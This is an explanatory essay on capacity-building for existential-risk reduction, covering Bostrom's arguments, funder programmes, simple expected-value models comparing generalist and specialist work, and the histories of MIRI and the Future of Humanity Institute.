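# Building capacity for existential-risk work: donors, researchers and institutions

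## What is capacity-building in work on existential risk?

Capacity-building is work that increases the money, people, institutions or judgement available for reducing existential risk later. An existential risk is a risk of human extinction or of the permanent, drastic loss of humanity's potential. The usual examples are nuclear war, engineered pandemics and advanced artificial intelligence (AI). Some people who want to reduce these risks study one of them and look for a remedy. Others build capacity by raising money, training newcomers and setting up institutes, so that people will be ready to do whatever work turns out to matter.

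### The basic terms

The philosopher Nick Bostrom introduced the concept of existential risk in 2002. His *Existential Risk Prevention as Global Priority* (2013) describes four ways the future could go permanently wrong. Humanity could go extinct, or it could survive without ever reaching technological maturity, which he defines as roughly the greatest economic productivity and control over nature that is feasible. It could also reach maturity in a way that is badly and irreparably flawed, or reach it in good order and later ruin its prospects. Bostrom noted that people who had examined the matter typically put the total risk for this century at 10 to 20 per cent, and he acknowledged that such estimates rely heavily on subjective judgement.

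A global catastrophic risk is a risk of severe harm worldwide, whether or not humanity could recover. Many funders prefer this wider term, including Coefficient Giving, a large American philanthropic funder formerly called Open Philanthropy. Its *Global Catastrophic Risks Opportunities* gives the example of a pandemic that collapses the world economy. Bostrom uses a thought experiment from the philosopher Derek Parfit to show how such a disaster differs from an existential one. Parfit compared peace, a nuclear war that kills 99 per cent of the world's people, and a nuclear war that kills everyone. He thought the difference between the two wars was very much greater than the difference between peace and the first war, because civilisation is only a few thousand years old and the Earth should stay habitable for another billion years. Most people think the difference between peace and the first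 war is greater.

Parfit's judgement leads naturally to longtermism, the view that improving the long-run future is a key moral priority. Bostrom calculates that if a billion people lived on Earth at any one time for a billion years, each for about a hundred years, there would be 10¹⁶ lives. Lowering the chance of losing them by one millionth of a percentage point (10⁻⁸) would then be worth 100 million lives in expectation. This holds only if a life counts the same whenever it is lived and value adds up across lives, and Bostrom says that he is simplifying. People can reject the calculation and still worry about a pandemic because it would kill people now alive.

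Effective altruism is a movement that tries to find, by evidence and argument, how money and careers can do the most good. Its history is hard to separate from that of capacity-building. Open Philanthropy's capacity-building team was previously called "Effective Altruism Community Growth (Longtermism)", according to *Global Catastrophic Risks Capacity Building*, a programme description from about 2024.

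The habit of asking about counterfactual impact comes from the same movement. Counterfactual impact is the difference an action makes compared with what would have happened without it. Someone who solves a mathematical problem may only have brought the answer forward a little, since another person would have solved it and now works on something else instead. The same question applies to a donor whose grantee would have found the money anyway.

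Direct research is research on a particular risk or a remedy for it, valued for its results. Examples include a study of which masks would protect people against an engineered virus, and much of AI safety, the research and policy work meant to prevent serious harm from AI systems.

### Two senses of "capacity"

Bostrom used the word in two ways within about a year, and the difference is easy to miss.

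Nick Bostrom's 2013 article "Existential Risk Prevention as Global Priority" discusses the capacity of humanity as a whole. He thought people could already tackle some small existential risks. Any state with a space industry, for example, could build a defence against asteroids. He expected the larger risks to arise later in the century, and to prepare for them he wanted humanity to become better at handling danger in general. That would take collective wisdom, foresight about technology, and the ability to mount a strong and coordinated global response. Better education, prediction markets (in which people bet on future events) and even biological enhancement of the human mind might help. He wanted humanity to reach a state with far better judgement, global coordination and technology, without corrupting human values on the way. But he did not think more of each is always better, because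 a civilisation that acquires certain technologies before it has the insight and coordination to manage them may be doomed by them.

*Superintelligence 29*, a set of notes for an online reading group, summarizes chapter 15 of Bostrom's *Superintelligence* (2014), a book on AI far more capable than people. In that chapter, Bostrom recommends building a support base of capable people who take the future seriously and can respond as new information arrives. One example would be an informed and discerning donor network, a group of donors who share information, advice or procedures when they decide what to fund. He also wants to shape how the field thinks together, including whether information spreads and whether people can change course when they meet a crucial consideration, an idea that would greatly change or reverse a judgement about what to do.

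Funders now pay for a support base under the name of capacity-building. The Open Philanthropy team wanted to find and support people who could become "helpful partners, critics, and grantees", and it is to their credit that they included critics. But funders still describe capacity-building in grander terms. In August 2024 Rose and Bergal invited applications on Open Philanthropy's behalf in *Funding for work that builds capacity to address risks from transformative AI*. (Transformative AI is AI that changes civilisation at least as much as the agricultural or industrial revolution did.) They described capacity-building as "building society's capacity" to navigate the risks, but they offered to pay for courses, mentoring, meetups, workshops, podcasts and the like.

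A larger body of well-trained and well-connected people may make society wiser. But that is a hypothesis about how Bostrom's smaller kind of capacity leads to his larger kind, and it needs its own evidence, because a field could double in size without improving humanity's ability to coordinate.

### What the support base consists of

Money is the most obvious form of capacity, provided it is not already committed. In *GCR Grantmakers and Senior Generalists*, a 2026 job notice, Coefficient Giving's staff expected to make around $1 billion of grants that year on AI and biosecurity together. They wrote that their biggest constraint was people, not funding, with each grantmaker responsible on average for more than $10 million a year. A job notice has reason to stress a shortage of staff, but the point is sound in principle, because grants require competent people to make them and to receive them.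 Money also takes time to put to use, and capacity that isn't ready before AI has transformative effects is no use. The same staff thought that timelines, the field's word for estimates of how long it will be before AI has those effects, were shortening.

A donor network helps donations achieve more by sparing each donor the work of investigating where to give. Forethought, a research institute that studies the transition to very advanced AI, is a small example. Its *2025 Fundraiser* (2025) reported that Coefficient Giving and Longview, an organisation that advises donors, had both evaluated the institute and were recommending it to the donors they knew.

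The second form is trained people. BlueDot, an Open Philanthropy grantee, teaches online courses on technical AI safety and AI governance. Such training is usually field-building, meaning capacity-building aimed at a single field. Biosecurity has field-building too, and Coefficient Giving's biosecurity team was hiring for it in 2026. The distinction between field-building and broader capacity-building matters somewhat in practice, because a person who knows only one field is harder to move to other work if the danger turns out to lie elsewhere.

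Institutions give such people salaries, colleagues and a reason to stay. The best-known case is the Future of Humanity Institute at Oxford. According to Asterisk's *Looking Back at the Future of Humanity Institute*, Bostrom was a young postdoctoral fellow when he learnt that James Martin, an IT entrepreneur turned philanthropist, planned to fund future-minded research at the university. Bostrom made his case to the university's development office, which led to the institute's founding. Capacity can also be lost, sometimes suddenly. Ough (2025) recounts in *The Misfit Prodigy* that, in April 2024, a short statement announcing the institute's closure replaced its website.

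Shared judgement about priorities is a less tangible form of capacity than buildings or money. Open Philanthropy's (2015) notes from a conversation with Bostrom give an example. They describe AI safety as being in its early days, when nobody could tell which approach was the most promising and the best one might not have been thought of yet. Agreement about how little anyone knows is useful because it discourages donors from putting everything into one approach. Without shared judgement, money tends to go to lower priorities. Bostrom had worried in 2013 that new funds would flow to minor risks that an established discipline could study by familiar methods, or to global catastrophes with little chance of being existential.

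The search for crucial considerations is hard to separate from capacity-building. In *Superintelligence*, Bostrom places it under strategic analysis, which he recommends as a separate objective alongside capacity-building. But good strategic analysis improves judgement about where people and money should go, and any sensible definition of capacity includes that judgement.

The last form of capacity is reputation and influence. In *Letter from Utopia*, an interview, Bostrom says he has achieved his aim of getting people to take the dangers of AI seriously, since some technical people, funders and influential figures in the AI world now do. A field with that kind of standing can get people to listen and recruit from good universities. But reputation is an unusual asset because using it puts it at risk, and a field can lose its standing by making a bad prediction.

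### Three hard cases

The line between capacity-building and direct research "can be fuzzy", according to Rose and Bergal, who had to apply it to real grant applications. They were unlikely to fund an academic laboratory's general research, but might well fund a training programme that the laboratory hosted. They expected many grants to have both a direct and a capacity-building component.

A single grant can produce both knowledge and capacity, and either can be lost without the other. Suppose a doctoral student's thesis develops a way to detect engineered pathogens in sewage. A funder might face such a case, since Coefficient Giving's career grants can cover graduate study, according to Granted AI, a directory of grants. If another laboratory publishes the same method a month before she submits, her thesis loses most of its value as a contribution to knowledge but almost none as training,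 because she can now do work that she could not do four years earlier. If instead she publishes first and the method works, but she takes a job designing perfumes, the result is still useful but the capacity is lost. MATS, which runs a research and seminar programme in Berkeley, raises the same puzzle on a larger scale, because its participants do research but Open Philanthropy funded it as training.

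The second case is research that draws newcomers into a field. *Superintelligence* is the standard example. The University of Oxford told the REF, Britain's periodic assessment of university research, that before the book there had been little rigorous academic work on how to control a machine more intelligent than people. It also said the book supplied core concepts that underpin AI alignment, the part of AI safety concerned with getting AI systems to pursue the goals people intend. Forethought's staff call the early work of Bostrom, Carl Shulman, Eliezer Yudkowsky and Paul Christiano crucial in prompting much of today's effort on AI risk.

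Neither witness is disinterested. Universities want high marks from the REF, and Forethought makes the point while asking for donations to research of a similar kind. It is also hard to know how many of those who entered the field would have come anyway once AI systems became impressive. Still, Forethought's staff make a concession that helps with the puzzle: these pioneers did not get everything right, or even most things. If so, a good part of the work's value lay in the people it attracted, some of whom went on to correct it. A flawed argument can build capacity, just as a correct one that nobody reads builds none. (A flawed argument can also attract people to the wrong problem, which is worse than attracting nobody.)

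Bostrom seems to have wanted both effects. In the interview, he says his aims included getting attention and developing the concepts academics needed before they could work on the problem.

Most conferences build capacity without producing research, but some do both. At Open Philanthropy, Rose and Bergal classed events as capacity-building and cited a 2023 workshop on AI alignment that FAR.AI hosted in New Orleans. They also ran a separate call, *Funding for programs and events on global catastrophic risk*, which covered topics beyond AI. The events they said they might fund included a retreat for law students interested in AI risk and a workshop for researchers who evaluate what language models can do. The retreat would produce acquaintances and perhaps some careers, but no findings. If two teams at the workshop discovered that they had been measuring the same ability in incompatible ways,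 and agreed on a better test, they would have done research in an afternoon that might otherwise have taken a year of correspondence.

Capacity-building can't be separated from direct work by listing activities, because the distinction depends on why someone values an activity. Many activities are valuable for both reasons and can reasonably be labelled as both. For example, a 2026 listing of Coefficient Giving's *Request for Proposals, Biosecurity* on an effective altruism website has tags for both direct impact and skill-building. The call covers projects such as cleaner indoor air and protective equipment.

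The overlap creates a temptation to excuse any failed grant by pointing to the other kind of value. A funder whose research grant yields no result can call it training, and one whose trainees all leave can point to the papers they wrote. Funders can prevent this by writing down beforehand which kind of value they are paying for and roughly how much of each they expect.

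## Why build a support base before knowing what work will be needed?

Money spent on training or a new institute can't be spent on research. Bostrom argues briefly in the last chapter of *Superintelligence* that this tradeoff can be worthwhile even when nobody knows what the trainees will end up doing. His argument is about AI, but most of it would also apply to pandemics or to a danger nobody has thought of yet.

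### Three tests for what to work on

Bostrom first argues that the value of a discovery is the value of having the information sooner, since a discovery often only brings an answer forward. That value can be very large if someone will use the information at once, or if other urgent work builds on it. Many questions in philosophy and pure mathematics can wait, and later thinkers (enhanced humans or machines) may answer them better. But a method for controlling a machine far more capable than people is useful only if it is found before the machine exists.

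He also wants projects to be robustly good, meaning that they do good across a wide range of scenarios, by means that people with very different moral views could accept. Well-intended work can make things worse. For example, solving a technical problem in AI may speed up the arrival of dangerous systems more than it speeds up the methods for controlling them.

Finally, he looks for what he calls elastic problems, where a little extra effort achieves a lot. World peace would be highly desirable, but a few more people working for it would make little difference, because many already do and the obstacles are formidable.

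Bostrom thinks that capacity-building and strategic analysis (the search for crucial considerations) pass all these tests. He is fairly confident that more of each is better, that a small extra investment achieves a lot, and that early gains compound. A support base can pay for analysis straight away and redirect its money and people when someone finds a better use for them.

He asserts most of this without showing it, and in an endnote he admits an exception, which is that more strategic information could do harm in his model of AI teams racing each other. He gives no such warning about capacity-building, although a larger field can do harm too.

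The claim about elasticity was also truer in 2014 than it is now. *The case for strong longtermism* (Greaves and MacAskill 2021) could still describe work on the safety of very advanced AI as extremely neglected. Open Philanthropy was the only major foundation that made it a key focus, and it spent under $30 million a year. The same funder planned to spend about $1 billion on AI and biosecurity in 2026. One more recruit or dollar makes less difference to a field of that size.

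Andrew Ng, then chief scientist at Baidu Research, said he did not work on preventing evil AI for the same reason he did not work on overpopulation on Mars: the problem was so distant that he could not see how to work on it productively. A reader of *Superintelligence 29*, where his remarks appear, thought the comparison misleading, because people would notice Mars filling up, but the moment when technical safety work becomes feasible might be hard to spot and might come too late. If Ng was right that nothing useful could be done yet, that was a good reason to put off technical work but a weaker reason to put off capacity-building, because people take years to train and could not be ready as soon as the need became clear.

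### Why the first donors and recruits matter

Bostrom cares about the character of the donors in a network as well as their money. He writes that it is especially desirable for the early funders to be astute and altruistic, because they may be able to shape the field's culture "before the usual venal interests take up position and entrench". Donors who come later find jobs, reputations and habits of mind already in place.

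He thinks it could be worth giving up some technical progress in the short term to fill the field with people who care about safety and want to know the truth, since they are likely to attract others like them. Suppose a new institute can hire either a brilliant engineer who finds the danger silly or a slightly slower one who worries about it. The brilliant engineer would publish more this year, but over five years the worried one would be likely to bring in more colleagues who care about safety.

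Bostrom thinks culture matters because a crucial consideration does no good unless people act on it. He imagines a project whose staff have spent years and millions of dollars on a prototype AI when someone finds that a completely different approach would be a bit safer. The staff could abandon their work, or they could find reasons to doubt the finding. He would much rather see AI in the hands of people who would abandon their work, though he admits that it isn't easy to build an institution that will end its own project on uncertain and speculative grounds.

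Caring about safety can conflict with wanting the truth. A reader of *Superintelligence 29* pointed out that crucial considerations overturn answers people feel sure of, so people should seek other opinions on the matters where they are most confident. A group whose members all joined because they feared AI is poorly placed to discover that AI is the wrong thing to fear. The same reader asked how anyone could follow this advice without having to take crackpots seriously.

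### How good does flexible capacity have to be?

A simple example shows when flexible capacity is worth more than specialised work. Suppose exactly one of two equally likely threats will prove real. A donor can pay now for specialised work on one of them, which is worth 10 if she picks the real threat and 0 if she doesn't, so its expected value is 5. Or she can pay for a flexible resource, such as a group of able generalists, and assign it to the real threat once she knows which it is. Generalists will do the work less well than people who prepared for it from the start. If they produce a share *r* of the specialised value, they are worth 10*r* whichever threat is real, so she should prefer them only if *r* is more than one half.

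If there are *n* equally likely threats, specialised work on one of them is worth 10/*n* in expectation, so generalists are the better choice if they are more than 1/*n* as good as specialists working on the right threat. A donor facing ten such threats should accept generalists who are barely more than a tenth as good. If the threats are not equally likely, the threshold is the probability of the most likely one, so donors have less reason to fund general capacity the more confident they are that the danger will come from AI. A donor who is 80 per cent sure of this should fund generalists only if they are more than 80 per cent as good as specialists.

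The example favours flexibility because it assumes that someone will identify the real threat in time. If the chance of that is *q*, and the generalists otherwise have to guess, their value is 10*r* × (*q* + (1 − *q*)/*n*). They beat specialised work only if *r* is more than 1/(1 + (*n* − 1)*q*).

| Equally likely threats | Bar for *r* if identification is certain | If it is an even chance | If it is one chance in four |
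|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 50% | 67% | 80% |
| 3 | 33% | 50% | 67% |
| 5 | 20% | 33% | 50% |
| 10 | 10% | 18% | 31% |

If nobody can find out which threat is real, the bar is 100 per cent and flexibility has no advantage. This is a good reason to pursue strategic analysis and capacity-building together, since generalists are of little use unless someone can work out where they should go.

The value of *r* depends heavily on retention, retraining and growth, none of which Bostrom estimates. Suppose that when the need becomes clear, 70 per cent of the recruits are still willing to help, and that after retraining they are 80 per cent as good as specialists. Then *r* is 0.56. With two threats, that is enough to favour generalists if identification is certain, but not if there is only an even chance of it. But Bostrom expects early capacity to compound. If the recruits have meanwhile doubled their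 number by bringing in equally good people, *r* is 1.12, and generalists do better than even specialists who guessed the right threat.

A donor who dislikes gambling on one threat could also split her money between specialists on each. Bostrom suggested something similar within AI safety, according to Open Philanthropy's notes of their conversation. He thought individuals should pursue the approach they believed best while the field as a whole pursued a variety. If value rises in proportion to spending, splitting the money between two threats is worth 5 for certain, no better in expectation than backing one. But the first money spent on a problem often achieves the most. If value rises with the square root of spending, half the money achieves about 71 per cent of the value that all of it would, and generalists have to exceed that to be the better choice.

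One could also build even more general capacity. Beckstead (2013) distinguished broad from targeted attempts to shape the far future, and *A Long-run perspective on strategic cause selection and philanthropy* lists several broad ones, including faster economic growth, better political coordination and more education. These might help with almost any threat, but *r* is tiny, because very little of the money spent on schools, for example, will ever bear on engineered viruses. A support base is a compromise, more targeted than spending on schools but more general than funding virologists.

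### Research and saving

Greaves and MacAskill reach a similar idea by a different argument. They defend strong longtermism, the view that the most important thing about people's actions is their effect on the far future. Critics object that nobody knows how to affect the far future for the better. Greaves and MacAskill think that several direct measures would, but for the sake of argument they suppose that none of them looks better today than the best ways of helping people now. (Their benchmark is antimalarial bednets, which save a life for about $4,000.) Even then, they say, society would have two good options.

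A support base could pay for research into which measures would work. If that research would very probably reveal an excellent measure, it is valuable even though nobody can yet name the measure, provided that later governments or philanthropists take notice of the results. For instance, a study with a one-in-ten chance of showing donors how to make their next $100 million do twice as much good is worth as much in expectation as an extra $10 million of donations.

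Society could also save, for example through a government fund with a longtermist mission that pays out whenever a good enough opportunity appears, in this generation or a later one. Future governments might spend the money on something else, but Greaves and MacAskill argue that even a 90 per cent chance of misuse over the next century comes to only about 2 per cent a year, while risky investments such as shares and housing earned about 7 per cent a year after inflation between 1870 and 2015. They expect future returns to be substantially lower, but still higher than the annual risk of misuse.

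The result depends heavily on how much lower the rate is. At 4 per cent, a dollar grows to about $50 in a century, so if it has a one-in-ten chance of being used properly, its expected value is about $5. At 2 per cent, it grows to about $7.20, and its expected value is only 72 cents.

Greaves and MacAskill also point to funds that have lasted. In 1790 Benjamin Franklin invested £1,000 each for Boston and Philadelphia, with most of the money to be paid out after 100 years and the rest after 200. By 1990 Boston had almost $5 million and Philadelphia $2.3 million. But a fund can last without still serving its original purpose. The gap between the two cities also suggests that a good deal depends on who manages the money.

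None of this shows that capacity should come before direct research. Greaves and MacAskill compare research and saving with bednets, not with AI safety, which by their own rough figures already beats bednets by a wide margin. They guess that $1 billion of carefully targeted spending on AI safety would lower the chance of an existential catastrophe by at least 0.001 percentage points. Research and saving are a fallback for people who distrust such figures. The philosopher Toby Ord considered in 2014 how the balance should shift as a danger approaches.

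### Is robustness only a dislike of ambiguity?

It is not obvious why anyone should prefer a project that is good in many scenarios to one that is better on average. A reader of *Superintelligence 29* thought Bostrom's preference for the first kind looked like ambiguity aversion, a liking for known odds over unknown ones. In the standard example, one urn holds 50 red balls and 50 black, and another holds red and black balls in unknown proportion. Many people would rather bet on the first urn, whichever colour they are betting on. That is hard to justify, because anyone who thinks the chance of drawing red from the second urn is below 50% should think the chance of drawing black is above 50%. Greaves and MacAskill call ambiguity aversion irrational and describe this as a fairly widespread view, though they cite philosophers who defend ambiguity aversion.

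The reader who raised the objection also supplied a reply. Planners may tend to overestimate the benefits of their work and underestimate the harms, which would lead them to overrate projects that are good only on a particular view of the future. Suppose a project gains 20 in one scenario and loses 10 in another, and its backers put the chance of the good scenario at 60 per cent. They expect a gain of 8, so they prefer it to a robust project that gains 6 either way. If the true chance is 50 per cent, their project is worth only 5, less than the one they turned down. The same error would not have harmed someone who chose the robust project.

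Bostrom did not make this argument himself. The argument also supports capacity-building less than it might seem to, because people who run training programmes can be optimists too and are apt to overestimate *r*. A funder who marks down researchers' forecasts but not recruiters' will be biased towards recruitment.

Bostrom said he wanted robust projects in order to limit the risk of doing something actively harmful or morally wrong. Anyone who thinks causing harm is worse than failing to prevent it has reason to care about that risk, whatever they think about the urns.

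The argument from flexibility doesn't depend on a preference for robustness. In the example with two threats, a donor who cares only about expected value will choose the generalists whenever *r* is above one half. Ambiguity aversion makes a difference only below that point. A donor who had no idea of the odds might accept generalists at 0.4, to guarantee 4 rather than risk 0, and she would then have to answer the objection.

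### Will people and institutions change course?

A support base is harder to redirect than money in a bank. A biologist who has spent ten years on vaccines has a laboratory, students and a reputation among other biologists. If someone persuades her that AI is the greater danger and she changes fields, she will lose most of these. Institutions can be even harder to redirect, because their staff have salaries to protect and can usually find an argument that their current work is important.

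It would be worse still if the people moved into harmful work. The skills that help someone make AI safe can also help her make it powerful, and Bostrom warned that safety work which brings advanced AI closer could easily do more harm than good. Suppose the generalists keep 70 per cent of the value in four cases out of five, but in the fifth they worsen the threat and do as much harm as good specialised work would have done good. Their expected value is 3.6, below the 5 that a donor gets by backing one of two threats blindly. Capacity has sometimes ended up serving other purposes, so it is less certain than Bostrom supposed that more of it is better.

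The natural reply is that he saw the danger of entrenched interests, which is partly why he would trade technical progress for recruits of the right character. Donors can also hold more of their capacity in forms that are easy to redirect, such as uncommitted money, short contracts and people with general skills. One drawback is that good researchers dislike short contracts.

Modest evidence suggests that ideas can outlast the institutions behind them. Forethought's staff note that the Future of Humanity Institute and the Global Priorities Institute, which published Greaves and MacAskill's paper, were both devoted to large strategic questions and no longer exist. Yet they describe a network of people in the American government, AI companies and regulators who are interested in such ideas and can act on them. This description comes from the same appeal for donations, though, and people interested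 in an idea may not change course because of it.

### What if nobody can foresee the main effects?

A more radical doubt is that people cannot foresee most of what their actions will lead to, and so cannot assume that more capacity will help. Greaves and MacAskill imagine a would-be longtermist in the Middle Ages. With hindsight, he should probably have tried to bring the scientific and industrial revolutions forward, but the idea would never have occurred to him. He might instead have backed the spread of Christianity, perhaps by violence. People today have reason to think that they too are missing considerations of that size, a condition called conscious unawareness. The same doubt applies to capacity-building, because it is a high-level subgoal, and the crucial considerations that Bostrom describes in *Crucial Considerations and Wise Philanthropy* can radically change the expected value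 of such subgoals.

Uncertainty about the effects of capacity-building is more troubling than ordinary ignorance about the future. A trip to the shops may change which people are born centuries from now, but a shopper can ignore this because there is no more reason to expect good effects than bad ones. Capacity-building gives us particular reasons to expect both. A bigger field may find remedies sooner, but it may also draw attention to how powerful AI could become and attract people who want to build it. These effects do not cancel out just because nobody knows how to weigh them.

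Suppose a donor knows only that the chance of a larger field doing harm is between 20 and 60 per cent. If success is worth 10 and harm is worth −10, the expected value is between −2 and 6. Greaves and MacAskill describe one natural rule for imprecise probabilities, under which an option is better only if it has a higher expected value at every probability in the range. By that rule, she can't say that building the field is better than doing nothing.

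Greaves and MacAskill don't think unawareness calls for a new way of making decisions. People always act on incomplete information, and a decision can be rational given the information they have. They can include a catch-all possibility for everything they haven't thought of. The best options may be ones nobody has thought of, but that doesn't make the known options any worse. Greaves and MacAskill also think it is too pessimistic to insist that AI safety work is as likely to backfire as to succeed.

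The point about unknown options is right, but it doesn't resolve the worry about capacity-building, which is about unknown effects of a known option. The catch-all possibility is relevant to that worry only if someone can give it a value. Treating it as neutral means assuming that the missing effects are neither good nor bad on balance, which the medieval longtermist would have been unwise to do. Greaves and MacAskill list cluelessness among the weakest points in their case.

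A defender of capacity-building can argue that unawareness is a reason to leave successors who may notice what the present generation has missed. On this view, a medieval longtermist would have done better to endow a school than a crusade. Greaves and MacAskill's examples of lasting institutions include the King's School in Canterbury, which dates from 597 and is traditionally credited to St Augustine of Canterbury. He had come to England to make converts, but the school's pupils now study physics. Part of the school's value therefore comes from teaching that its founder never intended, which is an awkward precedent for donors who want a support base to stay loyal to their aims.

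Unawareness also counts against direct research, and against bednets, whose effects centuries from now are just as hard to foresee. It therefore gives a donor a reason to prefer research to capacity only if capacity is more likely to have unforeseen effects. It probably is, because a movement of ambitious people will do things that none of its founders planned, while the use of a better mask is fairly predictable.

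## How were the first research institutions built, and why did some close?

### From the Singularity Institute to MIRI

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a self-taught writer on AI, founded the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence in 2000 with Brian and Sabine Atkins. They wanted to bring about AI more intelligent than people as fast as possible, because they assumed that greater intelligence would bring greater morality. When Yudkowsky looked into how to make such a machine friendly, he concluded that the assumption was completely wrong, and around 2003 the institute turned to that problem instead. Anyone who had given money to speed the machines up was by then paying for work on their dangers. The story comes from a strategy update that MIRI published in early 2024. (MIRI, short for Machine Intelligence Research Institute, is the name the Singularity Institute took in 2013.)

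At first Yudkowsky appealed to people directly, and it went badly. MIRI's *2013 in Review* describes an audience that liked future technology but answered basic arguments about it with something like free association. He decided to look first for people who wanted to reason better and tell them about AI later. To reach them, he wrote the Sequences, a long series of essays on reasoning, and *Harry Potter and the Methods of Rationality*, an online novel in which Harry thinks like a scientist.

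From about 2006 to 2012 the institute spent most of its effort on what people would now call capacity-building. It ran a yearly public conference, the Singularity Summit, at first with Stanford University and with money from the investor Peter Thiel. It also taught rationality and put a lot of work into LessWrong, an online forum on the subject. *The Singularity Wars*, an essay on the period, calls the rationality work highly successful at recruiting clever and committed people, but a distraction as a strategy for saving humanity from AI.

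The institute gave most of this up within a few months, partly because Singularity University, a Californian organisation that runs courses on new technology, offered to buy the Summit in 2012. The sale closed that December. MIRI's staff later said that they would otherwise have kept running the Summit. As part of the deal, MIRI dropped "Singularity" from its name to avoid confusion with the buyer. The rationality training went to a separate body, the Center for Applied Rationality.

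MIRI (2013) said it would do less outreach from then on because it was unsure that more would achieve much, and because institutes at Oxford and Cambridge had begun to do the same work with a prestige that MIRI could not match.

MIRI then had to decide what kind of research to do. It could have written up existing ideas, worked on strategy, or tackled the philosophical problems of giving a machine humane values, but it chose mathematics, partly for reasons of recruitment. Its staff thought that good strategic research was hard to buy, since very few people could do it and most of what they knew existed only in conversation. A mathematician can take up a clearly stated problem without caring whether it matters to the world. One problem MIRI had in mind was the Löbian obstacle, which arises when a machine that relies on formal proof has to decide whether to trust a successor that reasons in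 the same way. When MIRI posted a draft result on its blog, the Fields Medalist Timothy Gowers commented within hours. Workshops for a handful of people cost about $5,000 each and let MIRI learn how to produce such work before it hired anyone.

People at MIRI had different reasons for supporting the change. In Open Philanthropy's *Conversation about MIRI strategy* (2013), one speaker from the institute says that Yudkowsky was more confident than the speaker about how AI would develop. The speaker supported the change largely because they felt technical progress had to start.

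MIRI also kept building capacity. *2013 in Review* (2014) still counts 12 papers and book chapters on strategy or exposition for the year, along with 16 interviews with experts. The companion review of outreach found almost no evidence that talks on AI at universities and technology companies had helped. But when people first helped MIRI, such as by donating or doing research, its director would ask how they had come across it, and the most common answer was Yudkowsky's Harry Potter novel. MIRI therefore planned to hand out more paperbacks, after distributing over 2,500 copies of the opening chapters in 2013, and to pay Yudkowsky to write more of the novel. The answers are some evidence that the novel brought in support, but they cover only readers who went on to help. They don't show how many readers gave up on the book, or how many of the helpers would have got involved without it.

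Luke Muehlhauser directed the institute from 2011 to 2015, and Timelines Wiki's *Timeline of Machine Intelligence Research Institute* credits him with making it more professional and improving its standing with donors. Larger gifts followed, and by June 2022 Open Philanthropy had given the institute almost $15 million, according to the EA Forum, an online forum for effective altruists.

### Research that failed, and a turn to politics

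In 2017 MIRI moved its main effort to new alignment projects that involved much more engineering. Spending peaked at $7.7 million in 2020, when the team was largest. That December Nate Soares, then MIRI's executive director, wrote that the work had "largely failed", meaning that neither he nor Yudkowsky had enough hope in it to keep it as their main focus.

This is close to the test Bostrom had set, which was whether a project's staff would drop years of costly work if they came to doubt it. MIRI passed, and could do so quickly because it had no outside body to persuade. But nobody outside judged the research either, so donors had to rely on the leaders' word that the programme was promising and, later, that it had failed.

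After two years of looking for better plans, MIRI made policy and public communication its priority in 2023. MIRI's *April 2024 Newsletter* (2024) explains that its staff had become more pessimistic about solving alignment in time and somewhat more hopeful that governments might agree to halt the most advanced AI development. GPT-4, the language model that OpenAI released in March 2023, had impressed some of them more than they expected. The public had surprised them too. An article by Yudkowsky in *Time* was the magazine's most visited page for a week, and the United States Senate majority leader, Chuck Schumer, opened a Senate forum by asking the guests for their probability of doomsday. MIRI's staff still thought policy work was very unlikely to save humanity, but they chose it because every other plan they knew of looked worse.

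One of them, Lisa Thiergart, dissented in a footnote. She thought that research was MIRI's greater strength in the longer term, and she expected more from influencing decision-makers at AI companies than from hoping for substantial regulation within three years. A reader of the update argued that perhaps only 10 to 20 people had ever tried an original line of attack on alignment, and that many of them shared the same assumptions, so their lack of success was weak evidence that the problem was too hard. Shared assumptions had also kept physicists looking for the ether for decades. If that is right, MIRI's failure was an argument for bringing in researchers who thought differently, a form of capacity-building that MIRI did not choose.

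The new strategy made MIRI's income less certain. Thanks to large gifts in 2020 and 2021, MIRI had not needed a fundraiser for six years, and when it next held one, it did not know how many of its old donors would pay for communications (MIRI, 2025). It expected to end the year with $10 million in reserve and wanted to raise $6 million more, which together would cover two years of spending. Donors gave just over $1.8 million and a matching grant added $1.6 million, bringing the total to about $3.4 million, more than half the target. At the $8 million a year that MIRI projected spending in 2026, the reserve and the new money would last about 20 months.

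By then about seven people, including Yudkowsky and Soares, worked on communications, while another team drafted an international agreement to stop the race to superintelligence. Little technical research remained. Yudkowsky and Soares's book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), reached seventh place on the *New York Times* non-fiction list, but it cost far more to produce and promote than it earned. MIRI reports that members of Congress found the book valuable, but says it is too early to be confident about its effects.

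### The Future of Humanity Institute

In 2005, when the Singularity Institute was still small and had few admirers in academia, James Martin gave Oxford over £70 million. Asterisk describes this as the largest gift the university had received in nine centuries. A small part of it funded the Future of Humanity Institute (FHI), initially for three years. Anders Sandberg, one of the first researchers Bostrom hired, writes in his final report, *Future of Humanity Institute 2005-2024* (2024), that Martin's first round of funding and its extensions came to £1.3 million up to 2012. He warns that the report is neither unbiased nor complete.

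With only three salaried researchers besides its director, FHI had to seek academic grants. It joined a European Union project on human enhancement and produced the required reports, while keeping some time for questions its staff cared about more. Later it worked with Amlin, a reinsurer (a company that insures insurers), on the risk that insurers relying on the same catastrophe models might all make the same errors at once. Sandberg thinks the work was useful but not a natural fit. Between 2005 and 2016, Amlin supplied a fifth of FHI's funding, private donors another fifth, and Martin's school at Oxford the rest.

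FHI published a lot in these lean years, including 40 journal papers and five books in roughly its first 20 months, though Sandberg concedes that staff may have written a fair amount of this to satisfy grants. In 2008 it held a conference on global catastrophic risk that helped turn scattered researchers into an academic community. AI was only one of the topics. It became central after 2009, when Bostrom began a book on existential risk whose chapter on AI grew into *Superintelligence*.

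After that book, FHI raised money easily. Open Philanthropy gave it £1.6 million in 2017 and £13.3 million in 2018, and the donation behind the second grant was the largest ever made to Oxford's Faculty of Philosophy. Staff could now start their own teams. Just before the Covid-19 pandemic, FHI had about 40 staff, plus interns and visitors, and they put desks wherever there was room.

Sandberg compares FHI to a greenhouse. Its researchers would pick a neglected topic, show that progress was possible, attract good people to it and then let the work move elsewhere. Allan Dafoe's AI governance team grew into the largest at FHI and left in 2021 to become the independent Centre for the Governance of AI. Jan Leike, who had worked at FHI, helped create reinforcement learning from human feedback, a method AI companies now widely use to train language models on people's judgements of their answers.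 FHI's biosecurity researchers noticed the outbreak of a new coronavirus in early 2020 and told their colleagues to prepare to work from home. Others at FHI set up a forecasting project that reached 10,000 users a day and advised officials in several governments.

Able people like these would have done something worthwhile without FHI, so it doesn't deserve all the credit for their later work. It has a stronger claim to credit for the governance centre, because Dafoe came to Oxford to build that team and FHI housed it for four years.

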